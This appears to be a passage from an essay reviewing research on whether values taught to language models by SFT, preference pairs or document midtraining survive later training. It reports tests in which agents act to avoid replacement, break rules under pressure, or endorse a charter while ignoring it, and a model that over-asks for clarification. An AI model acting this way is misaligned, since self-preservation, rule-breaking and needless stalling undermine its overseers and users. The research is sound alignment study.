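Tests of this kind have had better results. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used SFT to train Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn chats in which a user asks for difficult advice, then tested it in situations unlike those chats. The model acted as a therapist whose client tried over many turns to get it to confirm a delusion, an email agent facing a threat to its own autonomy, and an agent under pressure to break a rule to meet a target. SFT brought a mild to significant improvement on every test.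 Training on Kutasov and colleagues' difficult-advice dataset, also made up of chats, had already nearly eliminated misbehaviour in tests where the model acted as an agent.

The team also tried preference pairs in place of SFT, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison on tests far from the training data. For each message, it added a rejected answer, written without the desired trait in the system prompt, and used a critique step to make sure the trait was absent. Ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers without making the chosen ones more likely. The team then switched to a bounded variant of DPO, which did marginally better than SFT on some tests, but not consistently, and was harder to keep stable. It concluded that pairs weren't worth the trouble. This is one team's informal judgment about one model, but the two datasets came from nearly the same process,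 unlike those in most comparisons.

A value can also carry too far. The same team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was underspecified, and the model began asking for clarification even when given "What is 1+1?". Every training example had called for clarification, so the model had learned to always ask for it. Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped prevent this kind of overgeneralisation.

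### Side effects on other values

Training on one value can change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight open models on each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy, creativity and deception. They pooled four public preference sets and had a Mistral model list the values in every answer. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and marked that answer as preferred. They then had the models write about 212 political topics and counted how often the target value appeared.

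The table shows the average share of answers that expressed the target value, for four of the eight models.

| Model | Original | System prompt only | DPO only | DPO and system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pretrained | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1, after SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
| OLMo 2, finished assistant | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, finished assistant | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

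DPO alone barely changed models that already had some post-training. Instructing them to express the value changed them far more, and adding DPO to the instruction raised their scores by a few more points.

Arora and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the original models with models that had both the DPO training and the instruction. Teaching any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating. Teaching honesty, empathy or legality made them refuse harmful requests more often, while teaching violence, deception and especially creativity made them refuse less often. Much of this may come from the instruction rather than from DPO. Running the same tests on models with the instruction alone would show how much.

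The effect of creativity may also come from how Arora and colleagues built the pairs. When only the rejected answer expressed the value, they swapped the labels, which they did for about half of the creativity pairs. Some of the source data came from sets meant to teach harmlessness, where the rejected answer is often the more harmful one, so a swap could reward an inventive harmful answer over a dull safe one. Differences between the values are also hard to interpret because the sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, and human annotators found empathy in only 38% of the answers they checked from the empathy set.

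In their results, averaged over all the models with the instruction in place, honesty appeared in 59% of answers at a β of 0.01 and in 16% at 0.9. Most other values followed the same pattern. This fits the standard derivation and counts against Bhatia and colleagues' claim that a smaller β reduces drift.

Arora and colleagues trained no models with SFT, so their study doesn't show that DPO has worse side effects than SFT. It does suggest checking for false comfort. Validation can easily turn into it, and a model that has learned to sound more understanding may be more inclined to tell the cat's owner that nothing could have helped.

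### What ordinary fine-tuning does to an earlier value

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the subject of later training affects how much of a value survives. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic documents. They then trained four copies on either general helpfulness data or coding data, two with SFT and two with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's own answers to the same prompt.

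ANIMA measures compassion using a set of questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. A judge model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 points, such as whether the answer considers the animals' interests. Before the later training, the tested model scored 60.2% on the 30 English questions.

| Later training | SFT, 5,000 examples | GRPO, 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
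| Helpfulness data | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding data | 65.2% | 30.3% |

(Earlier versions of the paper gave the GRPO scores as 18.7% and 32.0%, averaged in a different way over slightly different questions.)

In one question, a farmer is considering culling wild horses. The model trained on helpfulness data gave the cost per head of shooting them from the air and did not mention their welfare. The model trained on code also called culling perhaps the most effective option, but its answer included the ethical problems and described fertility control and rehoming. The gap between these two SFT models was nearly as large on questions in other languages, although all the later training was in English.

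Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training displaces values it doesn't mention. The compassion scores fit this, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the helpfulness data made the model worse at answering questions in general. ANIMA includes control questions that check whether a model limits its moral concern to things that could plausibly be sentient. The score on these fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness SFT and rose to 78% after coding SFT. A loss of compassion alone shouldn't make a model worse at recognising what can't suffer. The helpfulness dataset, Dolly, also has known errors and truncated instructions, so a better-written one might do much less damage.

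Their evidence on moral reasoning beyond animals is weaker. On 67 English questions, the coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. In a separate run that also covered Malay and Hindi, its lead on the same English questions was only 2.8 points, which could easily be chance.

The lower GRPO scores don't show that reinforcement learning erodes values more than SFT does. The GRPO runs for helpfulness and coding used different reward models, and there is no particular reason to expect either to favour compassion. The helpfulness runs also used different prompts for SFT and GRPO. It is also unclear whether coding data is unusually harmless or this helpfulness data is unusually harmful, because there is no third subject, such as mathematics, to compare them with.

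Developers can also limit the damage by changing the objective of the later training. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives, including SFT and DPO, while holding the data, model architecture and optimisation fixed. With small amounts of harmless data, the choice of objective made little difference. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, both SFT and DPO made models more inclined to endorse statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Neither fine-tuning with a KL penalty nor ORPO, a preference method that includes an SFT term, produced a statistically significant change. The comparison doesn't show whether values taught by SFT are easier to remove than values taught by DPO, because it tested only how the two methods disturb what is already in a model.

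### What reinforcement learning preserved

Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence more favourably. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

1. SFT on general data, mostly harmless work such as mathematics and coding.
2. Training on documents about the constitution, followed by the same general SFT.
3. The constitution documents, followed by high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
4. The constitution documents, followed by high-quality SFT on questions about the model's own values.

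All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The versions with constitution documents and good SFT data kept their advantage on honeypot tests, questions about the constitution and an automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that the earlier training worked better when combined with reinforcement learning.

But this reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the earlier training. The researchers thought these environments were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. That gave the first version a good chance to catch up, but this kind of training was also the least likely to work against the constitution. In these runs, they didn't test reinforcement learning on mathematics or code alone, on pleasing users, or in environments where a model can earn a reward by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods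 to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

The four versions also don't show what high-quality SFT does by itself, because both versions that received it had already been trained on the documents. None of the four was trained on preference pairs.

OpenAI tested one of the missing kinds of reinforcement learning, with less encouraging results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AIs that choose the right action. The second was trained on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers, without any safety training.

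On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models still differed in the expected order. In more realistic chat tests, the models trained on documents about good and bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the model trained without documents. In tests with agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

Behaviour improved on most of the chat tests during reinforcement learning, so some of the gap may have closed because every model got better. The documents were also stories and articles about AIs in particular dilemmas, whereas Anthropic's explained a constitution and described Claude. The two results can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that a value is more likely to survive later training that rewards something similar than later training that ignores it.

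### Is conversation the problem?

Some researchers see a common cause in these results. On this view, training on conversations teaches a model how to behave in conversations, while training on documents changes what the model expects an AI to be like, and so reaches further and lasts longer. If so, both SFT and preference pairs would share the same limit, and choosing between them would matter less than adding documents. (Many papers call this stage "midtraining", because it often comes between pretraining and SFT.)

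Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report the largest difference in favour of documents, in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained one copy of a Llama assistant on about 2,500 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals, and another on about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs in which an AI gave a compassionate answer. They then trained both on ordinary conversations and tested them on an early version of ANIMA.

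| Ordinary examples after the compassion training | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The two training sets had about the same number of examples, but the documents were much longer. The document model trained on every token, while the question-and-answer model trained only on the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. In total, the document model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the question-and-answer model on 0.19 million, a ratio of 27 to 1. The documents also asserted that AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals, whereas the answers only showed an AI being compassionate.

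The judge could have added to the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same templates, the Gemini documents led to the highest score, 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Gemini may have written better documents, or it may have given higher grades to answers that resembled its own writing.

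The later scores are evidence against the idea that training on documents makes a value last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh call document training more robust because its model was still ahead after 2,500 ordinary examples. But that model had lost 29 points, while the question-and-answer model had lost none. After 5,000 examples, training on data that had nothing to do with animals had raised both models' compassion scores, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

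Kutasov and colleagues matched the content much more closely. They turned each document about the constitution into a chat by having Claude write a question that the document could answer, and used a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer. A difference in content is therefore unlikely to explain why training on documents produced better factual recall than training on chats. Documents did only slightly better on open-ended questions, which are closer to a test of behaviour.

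They suggest that a model is used to absorbing facts from documents because it learned most facts that way in pretraining. When a chat contains an unfamiliar fact, the model may learn instead that the assistant makes things up on this topic. This is a plausible account of how models learn facts about a constitution. It is less relevant to learning from demonstrations. A long article about Claude's honesty is an odd reply to a question and doesn't show Claude being honest with anyone, so developers wouldn't use such replies to teach frankness through SFT.

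### When demonstrations fit more than one value

A stronger argument for documents is that demonstrations often leave the value behind them unclear. Li and colleagues illustrated this by writing chats in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The preferences were consistent with valuing either affordable things or American things. The researchers first trained one Llama model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. They then used SFT to train both models on the same chats.

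The first model went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and cheese chats together. Because the two models differed only in their documents, the comparison shows that documents can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. It doesn't show that documents were necessary, since a few chats about an expensive American cheese and a cheap French one might have resolved the ambiguity just as well.

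Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. The SFT data were single-turn chats that followed a spec explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Training on documents about the spec and then on these chats reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. SFT without the documents, on answers that included written reasoning, left it at 48% and 14% respectively.

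The runs with documents used 41 million more training tokens than the runs without, so the comparison was not matched for total data. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by increasing the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. Documents helped at every number of chats, and reaching the same result without them took 10 to 60 times as many chats. With enough chats that included reasoning, though, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour without any documents.

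Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how little contrary data it takes to undo the effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a fair charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then used SFT on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter later called for a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time.

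They then repeated the SFT after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with assignments in which the charter and the price disagreed and the answer chose the cheaper crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The loss covered only the answers, which made up about 2% of each 300- to 1,200-token example, so the model trained on roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of contrary answers. The effect also worked in reverse. A model that had trained on documents about profit chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time, and 46% after 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

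Ordinary chat tests didn't reveal the change. Both charter models could recall the charter and endorsed it about equally often.

Charter documents also helped models only a little with rules that SFT left out. Baines and colleagues used SFT to demonstrate five of the charter's seven clauses and tested the other two. In their largest model, compliance with those two clauses was 19% without charter documents and 53% with them. In a smaller model it rose only from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank further when they removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Much of the apparent learning from documents may therefore come from the demonstrations they contain.

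The training method also made a difference. Baines and colleagues taught another model the ambiguous assignments by either SFT or GRPO. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control model after SFT, but by only 8 after GRPO without written reasoning. In versions that reasoned before answering, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The same documents and tasks can thus lead to different behaviour under different training objectives, and nobody has yet run this experiment with preference pairs. Most of these results come from a single run per condition in one artificial setting, but the fall from 90% to 13% is too large to put down to chance, and Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in models of three sizes.

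### What this means for SFT and pairs

These findings give developers no reason to expect values learned from preference pairs to last longer than those learned from SFT, because the persistence studies began with values taught by documents, SFT or both. There is good evidence that SFT on chats can improve behaviour in agents, and Google DeepMind's trial suggests that preference pairs add little. The drop in character from chat to email came after training with both methods, so it doesn't count against either one in particular.

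The charter experiment suggests that preference pairs are better used to specify which value a model learns than to make a value more durable. Both answers in a pair respond to the same message, so the developer can choose a message on which two possible values disagree and reject the answer that follows the wrong one. For example, if every frank demonstration also answers a direct question, the student may have learned to tell hard truths, or only to answer what users ask. The developer could then use a message from an owner who asks how to word a notice about their cat's death and mentions in passing that they plan to give their other cat a laxative for straining. The chosen answer helps with the notice and warns that the other cat may have a blocked bladder and needs a vet now, while the rejected answer only helps with the notice.

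An SFT demonstration could use the same message and the chosen answer, and the charter results show that SFT can be very sensitive to a few such examples. It is not yet known whether the rejected answer adds anything, but this would be inexpensive to test. A team could add 20, 50 or 160 of these messages to otherwise ambiguous training sets, as demonstrations for one copy of the model and as preference pairs for the other, and see which copy needs fewer.

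### Testing persistence directly

A direct test of persistence would apply the same later training to three copies of a model: one trained on the value with SFT, one trained on it with DPO, and one not trained on it. The SFT and DPO copies need to start with about equal scores on the value, because otherwise the higher score has more room to fall. Using an earlier checkpoint of whichever is ahead can even them out. The third copy is essential because later training changes scores by itself, as it did when ordinary conversations raised the question-and-answer model from 41.7% to 51.7% on ANIMA.

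If $v(n)$ is a copy's score after $n$ examples of later training, the share of the original advantage that remains is

$$R(n) = \frac{v_{\text{trained}}(n) - v_{\text{untrained}}(n)}{v_{\text{trained}}(0) - v_{\text{untrained}}(0)}$$

Here are some invented scores for admitting a painful fact:

| | Untrained copy | SFT copy | DPO copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
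| After 5,000 ordinary conversations | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Share of the advantage left | – | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The SFT copy's score fell by only 0.05, but half of its advantage has gone, because ordinary conversations also made the untrained copy franker.

The result could depend on the later training, so one kind isn't enough. Four would cover most of what developers do:

1. SFT on well-written general conversations, and separately on code, to check the contrast that Seawell and colleagues found without Dolly's faults.
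2. Preference training on general pairs such as UltraFeedback. In Olmo, a DPO stage lowered the cautious values that SFT had just raised.
3. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code with checkable answers, which the harmlessness runs on Claude left out.
4. SFT in which 2% of the examples contradict the value. With 5,000 examples, 100 of them would offer false comfort.

The team should save several checkpoints during each run, because a gap at 2,500 examples can disappear by 5,000. At each checkpoint, it should repeat the chat test, the pressure test with two objections, and the clinic email. Asking the model whether it values honesty can't replace these tests, because the charter model still endorsed its charter after it had stopped following it.
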